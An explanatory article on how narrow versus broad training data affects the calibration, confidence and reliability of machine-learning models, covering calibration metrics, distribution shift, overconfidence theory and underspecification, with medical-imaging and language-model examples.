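# Does narrow training data make a model's predictions more confident or more reliable than broad data?

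## What narrow, broad, confident and reliable mean

A machine-learning model is fitted to examples, so its predictions depend on which examples its developers collected. Narrow training data comes from few sources, settings, periods or kinds of input, such as the chest X-rays of one hospital or a few thousand conversations written by one team. Broad training data covers many sources, settings and kinds of input. The choice affects how accurate the model is, how high a probability it assigns to its answers, and how well both hold up on inputs unlike the training data.

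Narrow data often gives a model that is accurate on new cases from the same population as its training data (in-distribution cases), with probabilities that match its accuracy. On cases from a different population (out-of-distribution cases), accuracy tends to fall further than the probabilities do, and the model becomes overconfident. There are many exceptions, and much depends on the amount of data, how closely the training cases resemble the cases in use, and whether the model had broad training first. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight image tasks with real changes of scanner, place or population. The classifiers that started from a broadly trained model had probabilities closer to their accuracy than those trained from scratch, on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution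 cases.

### Narrow data and small data

A dataset's narrowness depends on where its data comes from, not on its size. Three hundred scans from forty countries make a broader dataset than a million scans from the same two machines at one hospital. People confuse narrowness with small size because small datasets are often narrow too, but the remedies differ. A flexible model can fit the noise in a small dataset, and more data of the same kind helps prevent that. It does little for narrowness, since the millionth scan from one machine holds hardly any information about another machine.

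Broad data doesn't guarantee reliable predictions either. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a model for diagnosing obstructive coronary artery disease that was developed with data on 5,677 patients from 18 European and American centres. When the model was tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, Austria, its risk estimates were too high overall, even though the disease was more common there (44% of patients, compared with 31% in the development data). The estimates were also too extreme, meaning too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones.

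The three main ways to build a model are to train it from scratch on narrow data, to train it on broad data and use it as is, or to pretrain it on broad data and then fine-tune it. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller dataset for one purpose. A fine-tuned model keeps much of what it learned in pretraining, so a finding about models trained from scratch on a few thousand examples may not hold for a broad model fine-tuned on the same examples.

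### Confidence and calibration

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes first computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns these scores z into probabilities that add up to one:

softmax(z)ₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The model's answer is the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by the condition

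P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

If a model is well calibrated, 80 of every 100 answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. If only 70 are right, the model is overconfident at that level, and if 90 are right, it is underconfident. Medical models usually give the probability of an event instead, such as a tumour being malignant, and calibration compares that probability with how often the event occurs. A predicted risk of 0.02 is therefore a confident prediction that the tumour is benign.

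Few test sets contain many answers at exactly 0.8, so researchers group answers of similar confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where group m holds nₘ of the n answers. A simpler measure subtracts overall accuracy from mean confidence, but it can hide errors that cancel. Suppose a model gives half its answers at 0.9 and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other half at 0.6 and gets 70% right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, a gap of zero, while the ECE is 0.10. The ECE has a weakness of its own, which is that its value depends on how the researcher draws the groups.

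Temperature scaling is a cheap repair for miscalibration. It divides every logit by one number T before the softmax step:

calibrated probabilities = softmax(z/T)

Developers choose T on a validation set, which is made up of labelled cases kept out of training. With two classes and logits of 3 and 0, the confidence is 0.95 at T = 1 and 0.82 at T = 2. Changing T doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues used this method to cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. The method relies on validation and test cases sharing one distribution, so a T chosen on one distribution may be wrong for another.

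### Ranking, sharpness and the Brier score

Calibration leaves out whether a model can tell cases apart. Discrimination is the ability to rank them correctly, and its usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve:

AUROC = share of pairs (one case with the event, one without) in which the case with the event has the higher probability.

An AUROC of 0.5 means no ability to rank, and 1 means perfect ranking. The AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it does not measure miscalibration. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that dividing every probability from an ovarian cancer model by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged but result in a recommendation against advanced surgery for every woman.

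The difference has practical consequences. The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, tested on 2 million patients. QRISK2 had an AUROC of 0.771 and good calibration. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the traditional threshold of 20% risk, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

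The opposite failure is a model that is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank cases. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who announces 30% every morning is calibrated, because it rains on 30% of the days with that forecast, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Höltgen (2026) makes this point about base rates in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, and assigns a penalty of 1 for carrying the umbrella on a dry day and 3 for going without it in the rain. With these penalties, carrying it is the better choice whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. A person who relies on the constant forecast carries it daily, for an average penalty of 0.70. A hypothetical second forecaster, also calibrated, says 10% on three quarters of days and 90% on the rest. A person who relies on these forecasts has an average penalty of 0.25.

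The second forecaster's probabilities are sharper, meaning they are closer to 0 and 1. For forecasts of quantities such as sales, *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measures sharpness by the width of the predicted interval, where narrower is sharper. Sharpness alone doesn't make a forecast good, because an overconfident model is also sharp. It is useful only when outcomes vary with the forecasts, which forecasters call resolution.

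The Brier score combines these properties in one number. For predictions pᵢ and outcomes yᵢ, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not,

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

and lower is better. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the derivation that splits it into three parts. Let wₖ be the share of cases that receive forecast pₖ, qₖ the frequency of the event among them, and ȳ its overall frequency. Expanding the square, then adding and subtracting qₖ², leads to

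Brier score = Σₖ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ).

The first term is the calibration error, the second is resolution, and the last is the uncertainty in the events, which no forecaster can change. Both rain forecasters have zero calibration error. The constant one has no resolution and scores 0.21, while the sharper one has a resolution of 0.12 and scores 0.09.

Brier scores from two hospitals aren't directly comparable, because the uncertainty term depends on the patient population. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows that always predicting the base rate scores 0.25 where half the patients have the disease and 0.09 where a tenth do. In the paper's simulations, predictions set 0.1 too high in one clinical setting scored better (0.064) than exactly correct probabilities in another (0.168). If a narrow model were scored in the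 setting it was trained on and a broad model somewhere else, the gap between their scores would reflect differences between the patients as well as the models.

Meteorologists call the first term of the Brier score "reliability", but engineers use the word more broadly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide it into consistency (the same behaviour on repeated runs), robustness (performance that holds up when conditions change), predictability (confidence that indicates when the system will fail) and safety (limits on the harm failures cause). Their paper is about AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, but *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) applies the same dimensions to ordinary classifiers. The choice between narrow and broad data mostly affects robustness and predictability.

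### Three ways the data can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. The standard types of shift differ in which part of the joint distribution of the input X and the correct label Y changes.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the relation between input and label, P(Y|X), stays fixed. It can occur when a hospital buys a new scanner or its patients grow older. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then given cartoons. A model that had learned P(Y|X) exactly would still give the right probabilities after the shift. Real models learn it only around their training examples, and a narrow dataset leaves more of the possible inputs uncovered.

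Label shift is a change in how common each label is, P(Y), while the inputs that go with each label, P(X|Y), stay the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) argues that this suits diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms. An epidemic brings more patients, but each of them has the usual symptoms. Even a flawless model loses its calibration under label shift. Suppose half the patients at the training hospital have a disease, and a certain scan means an 80% chance of it, or odds of 4 to 1. At a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, the odds for the same scan are nine times lower, so the chance is about 31%, but the model still predicts 80%. It also still ranks patients in the same order, and its AUROC doesn't change.

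Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). It happens, for example, when psychiatrists revise the criteria for a diagnosis, or when an American moves to a region with a different name for soft drinks. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls concept shift perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because P(Y|X) is what a model estimates. The inputs may look the same as before, in which case checking them would not reveal the problem. Shortcuts cause similar trouble. These are features, such as the make of a scanner, that predict the label only in the training data.

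Real changes often mix the three, and one can be mistaken for another. A new scanner, for example, can alter a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in disease frequency. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, warn that correcting for label shift can badly damage calibration when the real cause is covariate shift.

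### An invented example

In this example, two models read the same kind of scan, but one was trained on scans from a single hospital and the other on scans from many. The confidence and accuracy figures are invented.

| Model and place of use | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow model, home hospital | 0.95 | 0.94 | +0.01 |
| Narrow model, other hospitals | 0.92 | 0.70 | +0.22 |
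| Broad model, home hospital | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Broad model, other hospitals | 0.80 | 0.77 | +0.03 |

The narrow model is the better choice for the home hospital, where it makes 60 errors per 1,000 scans against the broad model's 120, and its confidence almost exactly matches its accuracy. A company that sells to other hospitals should choose the broad model. At those hospitals, the narrow model's accuracy drops by 24 points but its confidence drops by only 3, so it makes 300 errors per 1,000 scans when its confidence implies 80. The broad model makes 230 when its confidence implies 200.

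The choice is less clear when scans come from both the home hospital and others. The narrow model is more accurate until about 46% of the scans come from elsewhere. With one scan in five from elsewhere, it is right 89% of the time, against 86% for the broad model, but its mean confidence is 94%. If a second reader checks every scan, the doctors may reasonably choose the narrow model for its extra accuracy. If a second reader checks only low-confidence scans, the narrow model is dangerous, because its wrong answers at other hospitals must have an average confidence of at least 0.73. (Its mean confidence there is 0.92, so this is true even if all its correct answers have a confidence of 1.) Temperature scaling at the home hospital would barely help, because the model's confidence there already nearly matches its accuracy.

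### The developers' confidence

"Confidence" can also mean the trust that developers place in a model after testing it. The narrow model's developers may have only the results in the first row of the table. In the terms of Van Calster and colleagues' 2024 paper, they have done an internal validation, which uses cases from the same population as the training data. To get the second row, they would need an external validation, which uses people from another place, period or setting. On the internal results alone, the narrow model looks more accurate than the broad one, with a calibration gap too small to worry about.

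Höltgen's paper shows that if a model's average calibration error over a whole population of cases is 0.2, fewer than 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 cases would show an error below 0.05. So a test of 500 cases is rarely misleading about the population it came from. The result applies only to that population, and a larger test set from the same hospital would not extend it to others.

Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students for comparison. According to the book, a classifier would separate the two groups almost perfectly, because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and many other things besides the disease. Held-back samples from the same collection would have given the same near-perfect result, which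 would have led people to trust the test strongly and mistakenly.

Conversely, a model that seldom gives a probability above 0.8 may still deserve a good deal of trust if its developers have checked it at twenty hospitals and found it right about as often as its probabilities imply.

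## How fitting a small training set makes a model too sure

A model trained on a few hundred cases may be overconfident even on new cases from the same hospital, with the same scanner and the same mix of patients. The overconfidence comes from fitting the training data. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its scores, to make the training labels as probable as possible. A flexible model can fit those labels so closely that they seem much more predictable than the labels of new cases are.

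### Training after every answer is right

The usual measure of fit is the cross-entropy loss. For one example,

loss = −log(probability of the correct label),

and training lowers the average loss over the training set. The loss is zero only when the correct label has a probability of exactly 1, which softmax never produces from finite scores. Larger scores can therefore always lower it a little further.

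With two classes, let s be the score of the correct class minus the score of the other class. The probability of the correct label is then 1/(1 + exp(−s)), and the loss is log(1 + exp(−s)). Doubling the weights of the model's last layer doubles every s. The model's answers stay the same, but the loss falls on examples it gets right (s > 0) and rises on examples it gets wrong (s < 0). While the model gets some training examples wrong, those examples limit how large the scores can grow before the total loss rises. Once it gets them all right, nothing in the training set limits the scores. Liu, Rony and colleagues (2022), in *Class Adaptive Network Calibration*, give this as the reason networks become overconfident.

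In an invented example, a model gets all its training examples and 80% of its test cases right. For simplicity, s has the same size in every case, and only its sign varies.

| Size of s | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 80% |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 1.60 | 80% |

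The test loss is lowest in the first row, where confidence equals test accuracy. But training minimizes only the training loss, which keeps falling in the later rows, so training moves the model toward those rows.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this happens in linear classifiers, which compute each score as a weighted sum of the inputs. They studied gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss. If some set of weights gets every training example right, the length of the weight vector grows without limit, but only roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million about doubles it. The training loss shrinks towards zero, but if the classifier that training converges to gets even one validation case wrong, the validation loss eventually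 rises without limit.

The proof doesn't cover a whole deep network, but Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained one on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. After 400 passes through the training data, the network got only 0.07% of the training pictures wrong. Over the next 3,600 passes, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003 and the length of the last layer's weights rose from 20.3 to 27.5. Validation error fell only slightly, from 9.1% to 8.9%, while validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. Soudry and colleagues advise developers to use validation error, not validation loss, to decide when to stop training. That is good advice for someone who needs only the predicted classes, but someone who needs the probabilities would have been better off with the earlier network, unless they rescaled the later one's scores.

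### The networks of 2017

Guo and colleagues had explained the miscalibration of image classifiers in much the same way. When they trained a variant of their 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while it was overfitting the loss. This variant had an ECE of 12.7%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet-5, a less accurate five-layer network designed in 1998. In other experiments, ECE rose as they made networks deeper or wider and fell as they increased weight decay, which keeps weights small. They were careful not to claim that any of these factors caused the miscalibration.

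These results are now mostly of historical interest. The team trained its networks with the methods of the time, and for CIFAR-100 it had only 45,000 training pictures for 100 classes. Later studies, reviewed in *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025), found that calibration varies a great deal with a network's architecture and training, and that some newer networks are underconfident. Cross-entropy training still pushes scores to be larger, but how far depends on how long developers train, how much data they use, and what restraints they apply.

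### Overconfidence in a model of the right form

Even a simple model that can't memorise its training data can be overconfident. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) showed this for logistic regression in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*. Logistic regression multiplies each of d input features by a weight, adds the results to get a score z, and turns the score into a probability with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Bai and colleagues assumed that the labels really do come from a model of this form, with true weights that the developer doesn't know. They also assumed normally distributed features and many more examples, n, than weights, so the model can't memorise its data.

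They proved that it is overconfident anyway, at every predicted probability p between 0.5 and 1. For small d/n,

p − (actual frequency of the event when the model predicts p) ≈ Cₚ × d/n, with Cₚ > 0.

Predicted probabilities below 0.5 are too low by as much as the corresponding ones above 0.5 are too high. The average calibration error is also proportional to d/n, so doubling the number of examples roughly halves it. The result applies when n and d are both large. In the classical theory, where d stays fixed while n grows, the error at a given p is about as likely to be negative as positive. Bai and colleagues think their setting is closer to practice.

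The reason is that the fitted weights differ from the true ones in both length and direction. If θ is the angle between the two weight vectors,

actual frequency = average over Z of σ(a × σ⁻¹(p) + b × Z),

where a = (true length / fitted length) × cos θ, b = true length × sin θ, and Z is a standard normal random number. The term σ⁻¹(p) is the score that produced the prediction p. Fitting picks up accidental patterns in the training set, so part of every score is spurious, and a is below 1. The term b × Z stands for whatever affects the label but is missing from the fitted score. It averages to zero, but it still pulls the frequency towards 0.5, because σ flattens out at high scores and an upward swing adds less probability than an equal downward swing removes.

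Suppose the true weights have length 1, and the fitted weights have length 1.2 and point 26 degrees away from them, so that cos θ is 0.9. A prediction of 0.80 comes from a score of 1.39. Multiplying by a = 0.75 reduces the score to 1.04, which corresponds to a probability of 0.74, and the averaging lowers this to 0.73. If the fitted length were right, an event predicted at 0.80 would still happen 77% of the time, because of the error in direction.

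In simulations, Bai and colleagues used 100 features, true weights of length 1, and training sets of 10,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 400 examples, with five runs of each. Logistic regression was overconfident at all four sizes, and more so with fewer examples. For a prediction of 0.80 in this set-up, the constant Cₚ is about 1.5. The formula then gives an error of about 0.015 with 10,000 examples, so the event happens about 78.5% of the time. With 2,000 examples the error is nearly 0.08, though the approximation gets rougher as d/n grows.

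Real images are not normally distributed, so the team also tested logistic regression on 25,000 images from five CIFAR-10 classes, with 3,072 features per image. The model was overconfident there too, both with the true labels and with artificial labels drawn from a fitted logistic model. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend on the proof's assumptions.

Overconfidence is not inevitable, though. Its direction depends on the activation function, which is the function that turns scores into probabilities. Bai and colleagues proved that the model is overconfident wherever this function is concave, meaning that it gets less steep as the score rises. The logistic function σ is concave at all positive scores. To get the opposite result, they built an activation function that gets steeper at small positive scores:

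½ + (z − sin z)/(4π), for z between −2π and 2π.

A model with this function was underconfident, but only for predictions between 0.50 and about 0.51. In practice, this exception matters much less than the usual overconfidence. Any activation function that rises and then levels off at 1 has to be concave somewhere, so none can make the model underconfident at every level.

Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, used the same geometry to work out what the model should have predicted. Their corrected predictor rescales the score and averages over random noise, using more noise when the angle between the fitted and true weights is larger. If the angle is 90 degrees, the fitted weights carry no information, so the predictor predicts the base rate for every case. The angle can't be observed, but Li and Sur show how to estimate it.

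### What regularisation changes

The results of Bai and colleagues are for training without regularisation, which means any method that discourages the model from fitting its training data too closely. A common form adds a penalty for long weight vectors, so that training minimises

average loss + (λ/2) × (length of the weight vector)².

A larger λ gives a shorter weight vector and smaller scores. The penalty also stops the endless growth that Soudry and colleagues described, because beyond some length the penalty rises faster than the loss falls.

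In the example with a 26-degree error, keep the angle fixed and shorten the fitted weights. At a length of about 0.87, predictions of 0.80 come true 80% of the time. This is shorter than the true weights, since the model has to allow for pointing in slightly the wrong direction. At a length of 0.5, predictions of 0.80 come true about 92% of the time, and the model is badly underconfident. (A real penalty would usually change the angle a little as well.)

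Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, analysed the effect of this penalty when n and d are both large. Logistic regression went from overconfident at small λ to underconfident at large λ. In one setting with very noisy labels and almost no penalty, if there were fewer than about 2.4 examples per feature, some set of weights could classify every training example correctly. The weights then grew without limit, and nearly all predictions moved to 0 or 1. The few cases that still got a prediction of 0.75 lay almost exactly on the boundary between the classes, where both labels were close to equally likely.

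The unpenalised classifier was overconfident even when it was almost as accurate as possible. With ten examples per feature and less noise, its test error was 17.4%, against 17.3% for the best possible method given the same data. The best method was Bayesian, which means it averages the predictions of all possible weight vectors, giving more influence to those the data makes more plausible. Clarté and colleagues proved that this method is calibrated in their setting, however few the examples, so scarce data doesn't have to lead to overconfidence. The overconfidence comes from picking one set of weights and treating it as if it were certainly right. However, the Bayesian method requires knowing how the data was generated, including the amount of noise.

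Developers usually choose λ by trying several values on a validation set. Clarté and colleagues compared choosing the value that gave the fewest validation errors with choosing the one that gave the lowest validation loss. Both methods led to almost the same test performance, but choosing by loss usually made the model much less overconfident. With few examples, it even made the model slightly underconfident, and with plentiful, noisy data, choosing by errors sometimes gave better calibration.

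Berta and colleagues showed why accuracy is a poor guide here, using a model in which each of two classes has normally distributed features. The error rate depends only on the direction of the weight vector, which determines what they call the model's expertise, while the model's confidence depends on the vector's length. The model is calibrated when its confidence equals its expertise, but training doesn't ensure this, and the regularization strength λ that gives the best calibration is generally not the one that separates the classes best. Guo and colleagues had similarly found that a 110-layer network's calibration kept improving as they increased weight decay well beyond the most accurate setting.

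### Large narrow datasets

These results depend on how many examples there are relative to the model's flexibility, how noisy the labels are, and how strongly the developers regularise the model, not on how many hospitals or cameras the examples came from. They assume that the test cases come from the same population as the training cases.

A model trained on a large narrow dataset can therefore make well-calibrated predictions on similar data. Guo and colleagues trained a 152-layer network on 598,388 pictures of house numbers from Google Street View, and its ECE was only 0.44% before any correction. This was partly because the task was easy. The network got just 1.98% of the test pictures wrong, and a model that is nearly always right has little room to be overconfident.

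A dataset's size can also matter more than its breadth. Suppose one team fits an unregularised logistic regression with 100 features to 10,000 patients from a single hospital, and another fits the same model to 400 patients from forty hospitals. The number of features per patient (d/n) is 0.01 for the first model and 0.25 for the second. If each model is tested on new patients from its own population, and the two prediction tasks are about equally hard, the single-hospital model should be much better calibrated. Adding another 10,000 patients from the same hospital would roughly halve its remaining calibration error on that hospital's patients.

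## What happens to confidence when inputs move away from the training data

A model trained on 10,000 patients from one hospital can produce probabilities that match the frequencies of disease at that hospital. The match depends on the patients as well as the model, so it may disappear at another hospital even if the model and the disease are the same.

### Calibration is an average

Calibration at a confidence of 0.8 is an average over all the cases that get that confidence, and the model can be more accurate on some of them than on others. Suppose a model gives 0.8 confidence to a set of sharp and blurred scans, and is right on 90% of the sharp ones and 60% of the blurred ones. At the home hospital, two thirds of these scans are sharp, so the model is calibrated, since ⅔ × 0.9 + ⅓ × 0.6 = 0.8. At a hospital where only one third are sharp, predictions made with the same confidence are right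 70% of the time. This is a pure covariate shift, and the second hospital has no new kinds of scan.

Narrow data also leaves some kinds of input out of training entirely. Li and Hoiem explain in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* that the training loss does not constrain a classifier's predictions where there are no training examples. They trained a network to classify faces as male or female using only people aged 18 to 59, then tested it on new faces from that age range and on faces of children and older people. The error rate rose from 2.8% on the familiar ages to 14.7% on the others, and the ECE rose from 1.3% to 10.9%. If nearly all of this calibration error was overconfidence, mean confidence fell by only about 2 percentage points while accuracy fell by 12. Answers with a confidence of at least 99% were 12 times as likely to be wrong on the unfamiliar ages as on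 the familiar ones. Temperature scaling, fitted on familiar faces, cut the ECE by 73% for the familiar ages but by only 20% for the others.

The size of the effect depends on the shift. When Li and Hoiem trained a network to detect objects in one collection of Flickr photographs and tested it on a second collection, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose only from 0.5% to 1.0%, though its average precision fell substantially.

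### A bound on the error elsewhere

How far can accuracy fall? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit for problems with two classes. They call the population behind the training data the source and the population where the model will be used the target. Let H be the set of classifiers that training could produce, such as all possible weight settings of one network. Then every classifier h in H satisfies

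target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½d + λ.

Here d is a measure of how different the two populations are. Half of it is

Half of d is the largest absolute difference, over all pairs h and h′ in H, between the share of target cases on which h and h′ disagree and the share of source cases on which they disagree.

The last term, λ, is the sum of the source error and target error of the best joint predictor h\*, the classifier in H for which that sum is lowest.

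The proof starts from the fact that h can be wrong on the target only where h\* is wrong or where h and h\* disagree. Their disagreement on the target exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most ½d. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that disagreement is at most source error(h) + source error(h\*). Combining these limits gives the bound, where λ is the sum of h\*'s errors on the source and target.

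For a model trained on a narrow source, the source error is often small, and it is the only one of the three terms that internal validation measures. The divergence term can be large. If every training scan came from one machine, two classifiers might agree on all scans from that machine and disagree on half the scans from another, which would make ½d at least 0.5. λ depends on whether any single classifier would do well on both the training source and the new one. If two hospitals define a disease differently, λ may be large, and more data from the first hospital can't reduce it.

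The narrow model in the invented example near the start had an error rate of 6% at home and 30% elsewhere. With a half-divergence of 0.25 and a λ of 0.04, the bound would allow an error rate of up to 35% elsewhere.

Developers can estimate the divergence without target labels, although they need those labels to estimate λ. To estimate the divergence, they train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better it does, the larger the divergence. If it separates them perfectly, ½d is 1 and the bound is useless because it allows an error rate of 100%. But accuracy may not fall much even when the divergence is large. For example, a hospital that prints its name in the corner of each scan makes its scans easy to recognise without making them harder to diagnose.

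The bound covers errors but not confidence. A model with a 30% error rate at other hospitals could still be calibrated on average there if its mean confidence fell to 70%. Nothing in ordinary training ensures that drop, because training compares the model's probabilities only with labels from the source.

### When the disease becomes rarer or more common

Under label shift, where only the frequency of the disease changes, the right probabilities follow from Bayes' rule. In terms of odds,

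odds of disease for this patient = likelihood ratio × odds of disease in the population.

Suppose a calibrated model gives a patient a 50% chance of disease at a hospital where 10% of patients are ill. The patient's odds are 1 to 1 and the population's odds are 1 to 9, so the likelihood ratio is 9, meaning the patient's scan is 9 times as likely among ill people as among healthy people. At a clinic where 2% of patients are ill, the population's odds are 1 to 49. A patient there with the same scan has odds of 9 to 49, or a probability of 9/58 (about 15.5%), but the model still gives 50%.

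The same calculation for other scores, and for a specialist centre where 30% of patients are ill, gives these figures:

| Model's score | Right figure where 2% are ill | Right figure where 30% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% | 30.0% |
| 50% | 15.5% | 79.4% |
| 80% | 42.4% | 93.9% |
| 90% | 62.3% | 97.2% |
| 99% | 94.8% | 99.7% |

So the model's risk estimates are too high at the clinic and too low at the specialist centre. Temperature scaling can't fix either error because it divides every logit by the same number, which leaves a score of 50%, a logit of zero, unchanged. The right correction subtracts a constant from every logit at the clinic and adds one at the specialist centre.

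The calculation is correct only if the likelihood ratios stay the same, and they may not. The heart disease model described by Van Calster and colleagues overestimated risk in Innsbruck even though the disease was more common there. Correcting for prevalence alone would have made its estimates worse, so something else about the patients or their measurements must have differed too.

### Rules that tie on the test set

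Narrow data can also fail to determine which rule a model learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), distinguishes two ways training can go wrong. In the first, a shortcut is predictive in the training data, such as the ink marks surgeons have drawn around skin lesions they suspect. The most accurate rule uses the ink, so all well-trained models are likely to share the defect. In the second, a rule that uses the shortcut and a rule that doesn't are equally accurate on the training population, so the data give no basis for choosing between them. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out cases from the training population.

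Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model of infectious disease, the number of infections in the early weeks grows at a rate of

β − 1/D,

where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. Data from those weeks determine the difference but not β and D separately. If infections grow at 0.2 per day, β could be 0.3 with D at 10 days, or β could be 0.7 with D at 2 days. Both fit the early data equally well. But in the first case about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second only about 4.5%. In the simulations that D'Amour and colleagues ran, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting started, and two forecasts with the same fit could have peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. The data were narrow in time, and more precise counts from the same weeks would hardly have helped.

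Researchers found a similar problem in real genetic data. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that a model can use one in place of another. Using data from mostly British participants in the UK Biobank, the researchers built 1,000 models to predict pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants. The models were about equally accurate on other British participants, but their accuracy varied much more on non-British participants. The models' accuracy rankings in the two groups were only weakly correlated (rank correlation 0.135).

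In both examples, the researchers chose the starting points or the variants. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed that chance alone can have the same effect. They took BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, and fine-tuned it 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

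All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new pairs from MNLI, and two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a dataset built to detect crude rules, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. Under that rule, "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". The models' accuracy on pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. Guessing would have scored 50%. Accuracy on another kind of pair ranged from 4% to 76%. All the models did badly in some categories, such as pairs that required understanding a passive sentence, where none got more than 4% right.

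McCoy and colleagues think that training can end at many sets of weights that fit MNLI equally well, so small chance differences determine which one a run reaches. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later research found that the models that did well on these pairs and those that relied on word overlap lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. If so, further training on MNLI would probably not turn one kind into the other.

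McCoy and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, a training set that covers more linguistic phenomena. Their results show that the kind of breadth matters. BERT's pretraining was broad, and MNLI contains text from many genres, but neither was enough to eliminate the word-overlap rule. A dataset with fewer genres but more sentence pairs like the swapped ones might have worked better.

The study measured accuracy, not confidence, but confidence is also a problem when several rules fit the training data equally well. A model's softmax probabilities don't reflect the other rules it could have learned from the same data. Suppose two models for a two-class problem agree on every scan from the home hospital but disagree on 40% of the scans from another. Exactly one of them is right on each of those scans, so their average accuracy there is 50%, yet each may be 95% confident. Averaging the predictions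 of several separately trained models can reveal the disagreement, but not if the models all make the same errors, as a hundred models that all failed on passive sentences would.

### Inputs far from the training data

Two well-known results about inputs very unlike the training data seem to conflict because they concern inputs that differ from that data in different ways. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that many networks become almost certain on such inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that networks' predictions tend to move towards a cautious guess.

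Hein and colleagues considered networks whose units use the ReLU function, max(0, z), or something similar. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within a region, each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. If all the features of an input x are multiplied by a growing number α, the scaled input αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are only finitely many. From then on, every logit changes at a constant rate as α grows, and the gap between the fastest-rising logit and the others grows without limit.

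Suppose there are two classes, and the difference between their logits in that last region is 0.2α + 0.1. The confidence is then 57% at α = 1, 89% at α = 10 and 99.996% at α = 50. Hein and colleagues proved that confidence tends to 100% for almost every starting input, as long as no two classes have identical weights in the region, a condition they regard as very weak. Temperature scaling only delays the effect, because when the logits are divided by T, α has to be about T times larger to reach the same confidence.

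Some classifiers become less confident far from their training data. A radial basis function network, for example, computes its scores from an input's distance to the training examples. Far from those examples, the scores approach zero and every class gets about the same probability.

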